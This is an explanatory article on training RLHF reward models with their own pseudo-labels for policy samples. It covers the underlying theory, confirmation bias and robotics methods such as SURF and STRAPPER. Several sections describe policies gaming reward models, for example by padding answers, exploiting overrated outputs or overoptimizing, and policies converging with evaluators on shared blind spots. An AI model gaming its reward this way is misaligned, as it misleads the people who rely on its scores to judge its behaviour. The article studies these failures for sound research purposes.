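# Self-training reward models on their own labels for policy samples

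## What does it mean for a reward model to label its own training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to train an AI system on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behavior. The system being trained is called the policy. It might be a language model that writes responses or a controller that moves a simulated robot. A second model, the reward model, scores each of the policy's outputs, and the policy learns to produce outputs with high scores. To provide training data for the reward model, an annotator compares two outputs for the same prompt or task and marks the better one. The two outputs and the label form a preference pair, and the reward model learns from many such pairs to predict which output a person would choose.

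Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with the question of who is president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The training data contain the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, but not the reason for it. For language tasks, engineers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number.

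Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a policy can generate new outputs almost for free. Self-training takes advantage of this by having the reward model label pairs of outputs that no person has compared. The model, or a successor, then trains on those labels, usually alongside the human ones. These labels are usually called pseudo-labels.

### How scores become labels

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the scores of two outputs, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

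$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, for example, the difference, or margin, is 1.5. The reward model's confidence that A is the better output is then $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82.

Training adjusts the scores to minimize a loss, where $r_w$ is the score of the output the annotator chose and $r_l$ the score of the other:

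$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. The strength of the pull on the margin equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, so it is 0.18 for A and 0.82 for B. The label that contradicts the model therefore pulls about four and a half times as hard as the one that agrees with it. This matters for self-training because the labels a model assigns by its own scores never contradict it at the moment it assigns them.

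The confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose responses score 101 and 100 and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The confidence is 0.73 for both prompts, and adding a constant to both scores for a prompt changes neither the probability nor the loss. A score of 101 alone is therefore no evidence that a response is good. The formula also doesn't account for how much human data similar to a given pair the model was trained on, so a margin of 5 gives a confidence of 0.99 whether or not the two outputs resemble that data.

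### Why the reward model goes out of date

The outputs that people compare usually come from an early version of the policy. As training changes the policy's outputs, the reward model has to score text unlike what it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned of this shift in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper on RLHF for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on the comparison data and on the optimized policy's outputs. Those outputs may have styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data.

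Collecting more comparisons of the old outputs will not necessarily close the gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training on the early policy's outputs finds the best approximation for those outputs. A later policy generally needs a different approximation, which even unlimited old data will not supply. They demonstrated this in a toy task with a two-dimensional action space and a reward network of four hidden units. They measured accuracy by how often the learned and true rewards ranked pairs drawn from the current policy the same way. Accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward first rose and then declined.

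Training favors high scores, so the policy tends to drift toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write that strong optimization pushes the policy toward kinds of output that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial traits can dominate the score.

Proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. Gold reward is the trusted score that stands in for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a large reward model provides the gold reward in place of human annotators. Overoptimization is training past the point where gold reward starts to fall while proxy reward keeps rising. An exploit is an output that gets a high proxy reward because the reward model is wrong about it.

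A common way to limit this is to penalize KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model can score accurately, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

Collecting new human labels is the more direct remedy. Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original language model's outputs. The new labels made little difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a descriptive style, so the shift does not hurt every task equally. But the summarization models required 60,000 human comparisons, compared with 5,000 for the style tasks, and more labels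 were needed each time the policy changed.

Some methods reduce the need for new labels without self-training. Ackermann and colleagues, for instance, give more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the current policy would be more likely to produce. Self-training adds new outputs and uses the reward model, instead of an annotator, to label them.

### The loop, step by step

In its basic form the procedure runs as follows.

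1. Train a reward model on human-labeled pairs. This is the base model.
2. Sample new outputs from the policy, at least two for each prompt.
3. Score the outputs with the base model and label the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
4. Keep the pairs whose labels have high enough confidence and discard the rest.
5. Train a reward model, the student, on the human-labeled pairs together with the pairs that survived.
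6. Make the student the new base model and go back to step 2.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows this order except at step 2, where it takes response pairs from existing datasets. The method keeps pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.39 for a score-based model. The illustrative pair above, with a confidence of 0.82, qualifies. Each round starts again from the human-labeled set and relabels the whole pool, so a pair that missed the threshold in one round can pass it in the next, and a pseudo-label can flip.

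Designs of this loop can differ considerably, for example in whether they use hard or soft labels. A hard label records only the winner. A soft label records the probability, here 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B, and the loss becomes the average of the losses for the two possible winners, weighted by those probabilities. If the student starts as an exact copy of the base model, the soft label already matches its prediction, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is zero at first. With the hard label, that gradient has a magnitude of 0.18, and training keeps widening the margin whether or not A is really better. He and colleagues use hard labels.

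The source of the outputs matters more for the problem of drift. A fixed pool of responses is convenient because it already exists and every round can reuse it, but it reflects whichever models or people wrote the responses and doesn't change as the policy does. Only samples from the policy itself represent what the reward model will have to score. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) generates such samples for each prompt and labels them with the base model. In its main experiments, however, the samples come from the policy before reinforcement learning begins, so they match the start of the optimization better than old data would but don't reflect later changes in the policy.

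Methods also differ in how they set up the student. He and colleagues continue training the previous round's model, which saves computation but carries over its errors. Xu and colleagues randomly reinitialize the reward model before each round, so old errors can survive only through the pseudo-labels. Restarting takes little computation in their case because they train only a small reward component on top of fixed features from a large model. Pace and colleagues give the two models different forms. Their base model compares two responses directly, while the student scores one response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

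### Origins

Self-training is much older than RLHF. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. The machine converges to the optimal detector if it learns from a teacher but not if it learns from its own output, though Scudder found that in any practical case it performs almost as well. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used a similar method to classify words with two meanings. Of 7,538 occurrences of "plant", 82 appeared with the word "life" and 106 with "manufacturing", and those 188 served as the first labeled examples. A classifier trained on them labeled the rest. Yarowsky then added the examples above a probability threshold, retrained, and repeated. Accuracy in the tests exceeded 96%. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*,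 brought the method and the name "pseudo-label" to deep neural networks, treating the most probable class as the true one. With 100 labeled images of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) brought self-training to preference learning in *SURF*. They trained simulated robots, drew unlabeled pairs from the robot's past behavior, and kept training a single reward model on the labels it had assigned confidently. He and Pace's work on language models followed in 2024. More recent methods, including *GRAM-R²* (2025) and *ConsistRM* (2026), apply self-training to generative reward models, which produce their judgments as text.

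### When the policy trains against the labeler

Policy samples, unlike handwritten digits, change in response to the errors of the model that labels them. The policy trains against the reward model, so its outputs concentrate wherever the scores are high, including where they are high by mistake. The pseudo-labels then come from the same model whose errors the policy exploits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reward model overrates long answers and the policy has learned to pad. A padded answer scores 3.5, and a plain one that people would prefer scores 0.5. The margin of 3.0 gives a confidence of 0.95, which clears a threshold of 0.8. The pair therefore enters the training set with the wrong label and trains the student to score padding even higher. This strengthening of a model's errors by training on labels that contain them is called confirmation bias.

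Pace and colleagues warn that an imperfect base model will often label pairs incorrectly, and *GRAM-R²* identifies the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels as a principal challenge. *ConsistRM* combines the model's current preference with a memory of its earlier ones. This should help with labels that change from round to round, but probably much less with a mistake the model has made consistently from the start.

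Related evidence comes from language models that reward themselves on mathematical problems. *Co-RL* (2026) examines TTRL, a method that treats the majority among a model's own answers as correct. As training went on, TTRL reinforced wrong majority answers more and more, and its pseudo-labels became less accurate. The parallel is loose because TTRL has no separate reward model and no human labels to anchor it, but the feedback loop is similar. Wang and colleagues describe a comparable pattern in which policies and their evaluators adapt to each other and often converge on shared blind spots.

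Self-training can still work. A reward model that is right about most policy samples will produce mostly correct labels for outputs that the human data lack. But the model's confidence and its errors come from the same scores, so checking how many labels are correct requires some judgment from outside the model.

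## How can a model learn anything from its own predictions?

The base model computes pseudo-labels from its own scores, which it learned from the human labels. The pseudo-labels contain no new human judgment, so it isn't obvious why training on them should improve a reward model.

*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) gives the likelihood of a dataset in which only some examples have labels. An unlabeled example contributes the sum of the model's probabilities for all possible labels. That sum is always 1, so the example has no effect on which parameters fit best. So unlabeled data can help only under some assumption about how inputs relate to labels. For a reward model, that means an assumption about how the policy's outputs relate to what people prefer. Most of the theory makes such assumptions for ordinary classification, where nothing is optimizing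 against the classifier.

### What one pseudo-label does

Let $m = r_A - r_B$ be the margin and $q$ the probability that the label gives to A. A hard label for A has $q = 1$. The loss on the pair is

$$L(m) = -q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, and that of $\log \sigma(-m)$ is $-\sigma(m)$. Therefore

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -q\,(1-\sigma(m)) + (1-q)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - q$$

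The gradient is the model's probability minus the label's, so it is zero when a soft label equals the model's own prediction. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove more generally, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, that a model already minimizes the loss on its own soft labels, so training on them may never change it.

With a hard label, the gradient that widens the margin has a magnitude of one minus the model's confidence. It falls from 0.2 at a confidence of 0.8 to 0.001 at 0.999, where training on a pair barely changes the model that labeled it. A high confidence threshold therefore favors the labels that the model learns least from.

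Another weakness of hard labels is that multiplying every score by ten reduces the loss on the pseudo-labels but leaves every ranking unchanged. Kumar and colleagues use this to show that self-training can reach the lowest possible loss without changing the model's predictions, unless regularization limits the size of the weights. (In RLHF, multiplying the scores by ten also makes a fixed KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.) In their experiment with images of digits rotated by gradually larger angles, accuracy was 84% with regularization and hard labels, 46% without regularization, and 44% with soft labels.

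He and colleagues justify their confidence threshold with a similar concern, that training on all the pseudo-labels would produce a model no better than the initial one. But the labels above the threshold are also the initial model's own predictions, so thresholding alone doesn't explain how training on them improves the model.

### How one pair can teach the model about another

Improvement has to come from the parameters that different pairs share. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 2 to accuracy and 0 to citing a source. In one pair, response A is one unit more accurate and is also the only one that cites a source. The margin is 2 and the model's confidence in A is 0.88, so training on a hard label for A raises both weights by 0.12 in a gradient step of size 1. In a second pair, the responses are equally accurate and again only one cites a source. The model's probability that this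 response is better rises from 0.5 to 0.53.

Nobody labeled either pair. The new information comes from the policy's outputs, where sources and accuracy occur together. Over many pairs, the model learns to use one as a sign of the other. Yarowsky's word classifier started with "life" and "manufacturing" as clues and learned other words in much the same way. But if the second feature had been padding, the model would have learned to reward padding.

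The choice of outputs to label therefore matters. A reward model cannot learn from old comparisons which traits occur together in the current policy's outputs. Old comparisons also bias a reward model of limited capacity toward fitting the wrong region of outputs, as Ackermann and colleagues showed. Training on pseudo-labels for policy samples can shift the fit toward the outputs that the student will have to score, provided the base model ranks most of those samples correctly.

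The labels can also be better than the student's own. Pace and colleagues' base model compares responses side by side, while the student scores each one separately. If the comparisons are more accurate, the labels will sometimes contradict the student and cause large updates to it. Pace and colleagues also pair the best- and worst-scored of several samples, which makes a correct label more likely.

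### Entropy minimization

Grandvalet and Bengio's own assumption is that classes overlap little, so that most inputs have a clear label. They add a term to training that penalizes uncertain predictions on unlabeled data. For a pair with $p = \sigma(m)$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

and its derivative with respect to the margin is $-m\,p\,(1-p)$. Minimizing it pushes the margin away from zero in whichever direction it already points. A weight $\lambda$ controls how much this term counts, and Grandvalet and Bengio show that a standard form of self-training corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The forces on the margin compare as follows.

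| Confidence | Margin | Own soft label | Hard pseudo-label | Entropy term ($\lambda = 1$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

A classifier can lower its total entropy by moving its decision boundary to a region with few examples. This helps if the true boundary lies there too. In tests on artificial data with two clusters, entropy minimization reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every example had a true label. The gains came mostly where the classes were well separated.

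Grandvalet and Bengio also tested labels unrelated to the clusters. The unlabeled data did no harm, because cross-validation on the labeled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero. Cross-validation can protect a reward model in this way only if the human comparisons resemble the policy samples.

The assumption of little overlap fits preferences poorly. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the correct margin under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.41, but both hard labels and the entropy term keep pushing the margin higher. Optimizing the policy may make this worse if its samples for a prompt become more alike and give people less reason to prefer one over another.

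### Altered views of the same example

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem that a model learns little from labels it already predicts confidently. An image classifier first predicts the class of a slightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, such as one flipped or shifted by a few pixels. If its confidence is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the classifier trains to predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Training a model to give the same answer for different versions of an input is called consistency regularization.

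Training on a distorted copy restores the gradient. Suppose a reward model labels a preference pair with a confidence of 0.999, but its margin on a distorted copy of the pair is only 0.5. The gradient with respect to the distorted copy's margin has a magnitude of 0.38, nearly 400 times what it would be on the original.

With 250 labeled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary pseudo-labeling had an error rate of 49.8%, compared with 5.1% for *FixMatch*. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with slight ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance. The confidence threshold mattered less, as a low one lowered accuracy by somewhat more than 1.5 percentage points.

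Results also depended on which images were labeled. With one labeled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when those images were typical of their classes, but training failed completely when they were outliers.

Park and colleagues adapted the idea to simulated robots. They crop a shorter stretch from each of the two behaviors in a pair, reasoning that a teacher would probably still prefer the same one. They accept only labels with a confidence above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, so the accepted pairs would provide almost no gradient if left unaltered.

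Text is harder than images to alter without changing the correct label. Flipping a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows, but deleting a sentence from a response can remove the mistake that made it worse. Rewording and reformatting seem safer.

Even then, consistency only corrects errors that differ between versions. An exploit that depends on an odd phrase might lose its high score after rewording. A padded answer is still padded, and the reward model will overrate both versions. Since the policy keeps whatever scores well, I would expect (from the mechanism rather than from any measurement)

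 robust exploits like padding to survive longest.

### When theory guarantees an improvement

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that consistency can correct wrong pseudo-labels. They call two inputs neighbors if small alterations of each can produce the same result. Their main assumption, expansion, is that the neighborhood of any small set of inputs in a class is at least $c$ times as probable as the set itself. They also assume that alterations rarely change the true class, with $\mu$ as the share of inputs for which they can. Finally, the base model must mislabel less than a third of each class, and $c$ must exceed 3. A student that best balances agreement with the pseudo-labels against consistency between neighbors then satisfies

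$$\text{Err(student)} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(base)} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

With $c = 5$ and a base model that is wrong on 10% of each class, the student's error is at most 5% if $\mu$ is zero and 7.5% if $\mu$ is 1%. The error falls because a patch of mislabeled inputs has more correctly labeled neighbors than members. A student that gives neighbors the same label has to contradict the base model's labels on either the patch or its neighbors, and training favors correcting the patch because that contradicts fewer labels.

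For preference pairs, the two classes are "A is better" and "B is better". The theorem requires each pair to have a single right answer, which is a problem when people disagree. It also requires that small changes rarely reverse the preference, but changing one digit in a calculation can do so. Finally, the base model must rank more than two thirds of the policy's pairs correctly.

Policy optimization works against that last condition in particular. Exploits may at first be rare and surrounded by correctly ranked outputs, but training makes them more common. Once more than a third of a class is mislabeled, the guarantee no longer applies, and enforcing consistency can spread wrong labels to pairs that were labeled correctly.

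#### Features that only seem to matter

Reward models often rely on features, such as length, that merely accompany quality in the human data. Chen, Wei and colleagues prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) that self-training can remove a classifier's reliance on such a feature if the feature is independent of the true label in the unlabeled data and the starting classifier is fairly accurate. They tested this on digits whose color matched the class 95% of the time in the labeled data but was random in the unlabeled data. Self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the color matched 97% of the time, the starting classifier was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered its accuracy to 67%.

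An example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.8. In every pair, one response is one unit more accurate than the other and is equally likely to be one unit longer or shorter.

- If the more accurate response is longer, the margin is 2.0. A hard label raises both weights by 0.12.
- If it is shorter, the margin is 0.4. The label is still correct, and it raises the accuracy weight by 0.40 and lowers the length weight by 0.40.

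On average, the accuracy weight rises by 0.26 and the length weight falls by 0.14. If the two starting weights are swapped, the model mislabels every pair whose more accurate response is shorter, and on average the length weight rises by 0.26 and the accuracy weight falls by 0.14.

A confidence threshold can undo the benefit. With the original weights, a threshold of 0.8 accepts only the pairs in which the more accurate response is also longer. Every accepted label is correct, but the length weight now rises as fast as the accuracy weight because the filter has removed all the evidence against length. Chen and colleagues' analysis uses all the unlabeled data, without a threshold, but they describe a related failure. In it, the model is already so confident about most examples that they barely change its weights, and a few uncertain examples increase its reliance on the spurious feature.

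The policy can also break the independence condition. If it has learned to pad its responses, the length difference in the example might be two units instead of one. The margin for a more accurate but shorter response is then 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the pseudo-label is wrong.

#### Data that change gradually

Kumar and colleagues' theory comes closest to the problem of a moving policy. It covers a classifier that is trained on labels for only the earliest data, then retrained on its own labels as the data change step by step. In one test on American high school portraits, only those from 1905 to 1935 had labels. The original classifier was 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits gave 77%, and working through the intermediate years in order gave 84%.

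For the rotated digits, the original classifier reached 32% accuracy, direct self-training 33% and gradual self-training 88%. Pooling all the unlabeled images gave only 38%, so most of the gain came from using the images in order. For a reward model, this suggests labeling new samples as the policy changes rather than waiting until the policy has moved a long way.

Their theorem bounds how much the loss can grow in one step. Apart from terms for finite data and imperfect separation, each step multiplies it by at most

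$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

Here $\rho$ is the farthest any example has to move, and $1/R$ is the target distance between examples and the classifier's decision boundary. The factor is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss also grows exponentially.

They assume that the class proportions stay constant, which holds automatically for preference pairs in random order. They also assume that some classifier can separate the classes well at every step, which again is doubtful where people disagree.

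The limit on distance is a bigger problem, because a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the limit holds. Kumar and colleagues tested this by gradually mixing fully rotated digits into the unrotated ones. The proportions changed slowly, but each rotated digit was far from its original. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the direct method.

RLHF usually limits KL divergence. If a policy raises the probability of one kind of exploit from 0.1% to 5%, the KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from always choosing the better-scored of two samples. But the exploits may look nothing like the outputs they replace. The theorem covers any shift within the distance limit, even an adversarial one, but a policy trained toward overrated outputs makes the worst case more relevant than it was for school portraits.

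### Theory for preference data

Results that apply directly to preferences have so far been narrower. *LEASE* (2024), a method for learning from a fixed record of past behavior, bounds the difference between the loss on pseudo-labels and the loss on true labels. The bound assumes a limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels, but that share is the most uncertain quantity when a policy is being optimized. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a wrong label changes the loss on a pair by exactly the size of the pair's reward margin, so confident mistakes distort training the most.

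In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label single responses instead of pairs. They train a language model without a separate reward model and treat a response as a winner if its score exceeds a threshold. With 1% of a preference dataset, their method outperformed strong baselines that used 10%.

Under their theorem, a threshold separating all labeled winners from all labeled losers probably exists if the two groups' scores have thin tails and sufficiently different averages. For 1,000 labeled pairs, a spread of one unit in each group and a probability of 95%, the formula requires a large difference, with averages about 9.2 units apart. The theorem doesn't show that training on the resulting pseudo-labels improves the model.

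A common threshold makes sense only if scores are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero. On a benchmark with simulated users, their method reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for a method with the same type of reward component but no unlabeled responses. The difference includes the effects of both the penalty and the extra data.

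Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a guarantee for repeated rounds of self-training. Their language model scores its own responses by the log of the probability it assigns them, without human labels. A single round can fail if the model spreads its probability over many responses. But over repeated rounds, the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls as the inverse square root of the number of samples.

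However, this theory defines the "optimal" response as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The theory guarantees that the model becomes confident and consistent, which can also happen when the model strongly favors a wrong answer. Connecting this guarantee to human preferences would also require assuming that people would choose the responses the model rates most likely.

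## How does it work in robotics and simulated control?

Simulated control is convenient for studying self-training because the policy constantly produces new behavior, and each task has a true reward that experimenters can compute and hide from the policy.

Annotators compare short clips of behavior, called segments, which are usually 50 or 60 time steps long. The reward model scores every step, and a segment's score is the sum:

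$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\Big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (joint angles, for example) and $a_t$ is the action. A label covers the whole segment, so the model must learn from many comparisons which steps mattered. Summing rewards over the segment also makes high confidence easy to reach. In the main methods below, the reward for one step lies between −1 and 1. Over 50 steps, an average difference of 0.092 per step gives a margin of 4.6 and a confidence of 0.99.

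Most of these methods build on *PEBBLE* (Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, 2021). The policy first explores without any labels, visiting varied states so that the first comparisons are informative. A teacher then labels some pairs at regular intervals, the reward model trains on them, and the policy learns from the model's scores. PEBBLE stores the policy's past experience in a replay buffer and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes, so that the policy doesn't keep learning from outdated rewards.

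Any two segments from the buffer can form an unlabeled pair, with no further data collection. The segments are policy samples from every stage of training, not just from the current policy.

### How SURF trains the reward model

SURF, by Park and colleagues, leaves PEBBLE's policy training alone and changes how the reward model learns. At each feedback session it draws random unlabeled pairs from the buffer, 10 for every human label, or 100 if the total budget is under 1,000 labels. The reward model then repeats this update:

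1. Take a batch of labeled pairs and a batch of unlabeled pairs four times as large.
2. Predict the winner of each unlabeled pair and use it as a hard pseudo-label.
3. Crop the segments in both batches.
4. Compute the loss, ignoring unlabeled pairs whose confidence is below a threshold $\tau$.

The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{human}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{confidence} > \tau] \cdot L_{\text{pseudo}}$$

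where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the pair passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments. The threshold is 0.999 for three tasks (Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah) and 0.99 for the rest. The unlabeled batch is larger because many of its pairs will fail the threshold.

Cropping shortens 60-step segments to between 45 and 55 steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives every step of segment A a reward of 0.20 and every step of segment B 0.08. The totals are 12.0 and 4.8, so the margin is 7.2 and the confidence is 0.9993. SURF picks a random length, say 48, and a random starting point in each segment, giving steps 4 to 51 of A and 11 to 58 of B. Both crops must be the same length because extra steps alone would change the totals. The margin is now 48 × 0.12 = 5.76, and the gradient from the pseudo-label rises from 0.0007 to 0.003.

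Cropping matters more when the reward is uneven. Suppose A instead earns 0.80 on each of its first ten steps and 0.08 afterward, which again gives a margin of 7.2. A 45-step crop that starts at step 16 misses all ten high-reward steps, and the margin falls to zero. The label still favors A, so the gradient is 0.5, and the model learns to score A's later steps above B's. That is useful if those steps follow from the early success, but it's a mistake if they are no better than B's.

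### What SURF achieved

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open a window or hammer a nail. They also tested it on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with simulated bodies called Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. The number of labels allowed ranged from 100 to 10,000.

With the same number of labels, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all the tasks. On four of the arm tasks, it matched a policy trained directly on the true reward. On Window Open, it took 400 labels to do so, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. Hammer took far more labels, with a budget of 10,000.

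On Walker with 100 labels, Window Open with 400 and Hammer with 10,000, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE when added alone, and the combination did best. Park and colleagues show these results as learning curves without exact averages, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed. But cropping also applies to the human-labeled pairs, so SURF's full advantage over PEBBLE overstates the benefit of self-training.

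Pseudo-labels helped without cropping, which is somewhat surprising because a label above the threshold has a gradient of at most 0.01. One possible reason is that the optimizer, Adam, divides updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so small gradients from pseudo-labels can still move the weights once the model has fit its 100 human labels.

On Walker, performance was similar for thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 and worse at 0.95. Performance was slightly worse when the unlabeled batch was seven times the size of the labeled one, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting the unlabeled data. Changing $\lambda$ had more effect than changing the threshold or the unlabeled batch size. When the policy worked from camera images, they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1 on two of the three tasks. The gains were largest with the fewest labels, 50 or 100.

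SURF updates its reward model on new policy samples during only part of the policy's training. On Walker, a budget of 100 labels allows ten labeling sessions, one every 20,000 steps, so the labels run out after about 200,000 steps. In a later implementation based on SURF, the reward model stops updating when the labels run out. The experiments therefore don't test whether pseudo-labels alone can keep a reward model accurate as the policy continues to change.

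### The similarity trap

Cropping assumes that a slightly altered pair keeps its label. In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption often fails for behavior. In their example, people prefer a clip of a car driving straight to one of a car driving crookedly but safely. If the first clip is changed slightly so that the car fails to avoid a pedestrian, people would prefer the second, even though the new pair is almost identical to the old one. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap. Consistency training pushes the model to give both pairs the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

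In Wei and colleagues' theorem, such cases count toward $\mu$, the share of inputs whose true class can change under a small alteration. With $c = 5$, a $\mu$ of 10% adds 25 percentage points to the bound on the student's error, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

The limits on reward make this problem worse. Each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, so if the two straight-driving clips differ at a single step, their scores can differ by at most 2. The model can therefore rank both pairs correctly only if the straight driver's original margin is below 2, which means a confidence below 0.88. If the model passes SURF's threshold of 0.99 on the harmless pair, it will rank the dangerous driver higher in the other pair, with a confidence of at least 0.93.

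A second problem arises when the model compares the safe and dangerous clips directly. Early in training, it may score them almost equally and assign a soft label near 0.5. A student trained on that label learns to score the two clips about equally, despite the fatal step in the dangerous one.

#### Peer regularization

Kang and colleagues respond by subtracting a second loss:

$$L = \ell(P(x_1), y_1) - \ell(P(x_1), y_2)$$

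Here $x_1$ is a preference pair, $y_1$ is its label, and $y_2$ is the label of another pair chosen at random. Since $y_2$ carries no information about $x_1$, fitting it well raises the total loss.

The gradient shows what this does. For a label that gives A a probability of $q$, the ordinary gradient with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$. If the pairs are in random order, $y_2$ favors each side half the time, and the subtracted term contributes $-(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Adding the two gives

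$$\frac{dL}{dm} = \frac{1}{2} - q$$

The formula no longer depends on the model's confidence, so a hard label always pushes with a force of 0.5, and a soft label of 0.6 with a force of 0.1, however large the margin already is. The margin grows until something else stops it, such as the limits on reward. This agrees with a theorem, cited by Kang and colleagues, that the best solution must rule out one of the two outcomes.

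The constant force makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. A label that contradicts the model no longer influences it more than one that agrees, so the model follows the majority of labels.

But peer regularization also lets self-training amplify the model's existing preferences. STRAPPER uses soft pseudo-labels, which normally don't change a model that already predicts them. With peer regularization, a self-assigned label of 0.6 widens the margin, which makes the next label more extreme. If the model initially preferred the wrong clip, it becomes confidently wrong. A label of exactly 0.5 has no effect, so the method can only separate near-identical clips once the model already prefers one.

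#### Results for STRAPPER

Kang and colleagues first added four kinds of semi-supervised learning to PEBBLE. Three, including FixMatch, used consistency training, which multiplied the state by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. All four outperformed PEBBLE on Walker and Quadruped, and the consistency methods did at least as well as plain pseudo-labels. But the consistency methods performed poorly on the arm tasks.

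STRAPPER, which adds peer regularization, matched or outperformed SURF and the other baselines on the arm tasks but lowered performance on locomotion. Kang and colleagues suggest that small errors cause failure more often when an arm has to handle objects. This is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of results over three runs per task and did not count the pairs that fall into the trap.

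SURF's success on the arm tasks also complicates the explanation, since cropping is a form of consistency training too. The kind of alteration may matter, because cropping leaves each remaining state unchanged while rescaling changes the recorded positions of the arm and the object. A difference of a few millimeters can determine whether a gripper makes contact.

### What a perfect teacher hides

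In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher is a script that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger total as preferred. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, and lets researchers measure the policy's true return, which serves as the gold reward. Park's and Kang's groups plot the true return but not the learned reward, so when a run fails, their curves don't show whether the policy exploited the reward model or failed to learn.

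The script also simplifies the problem, because it makes no mistakes and scores behavior by summing rewards, exactly as the reward model assumes. A person might reject a whole clip for one bad moment, but the script does so only if the true reward contains a large enough penalty. Kang and colleagues' experiments therefore test their driving example only indirectly.

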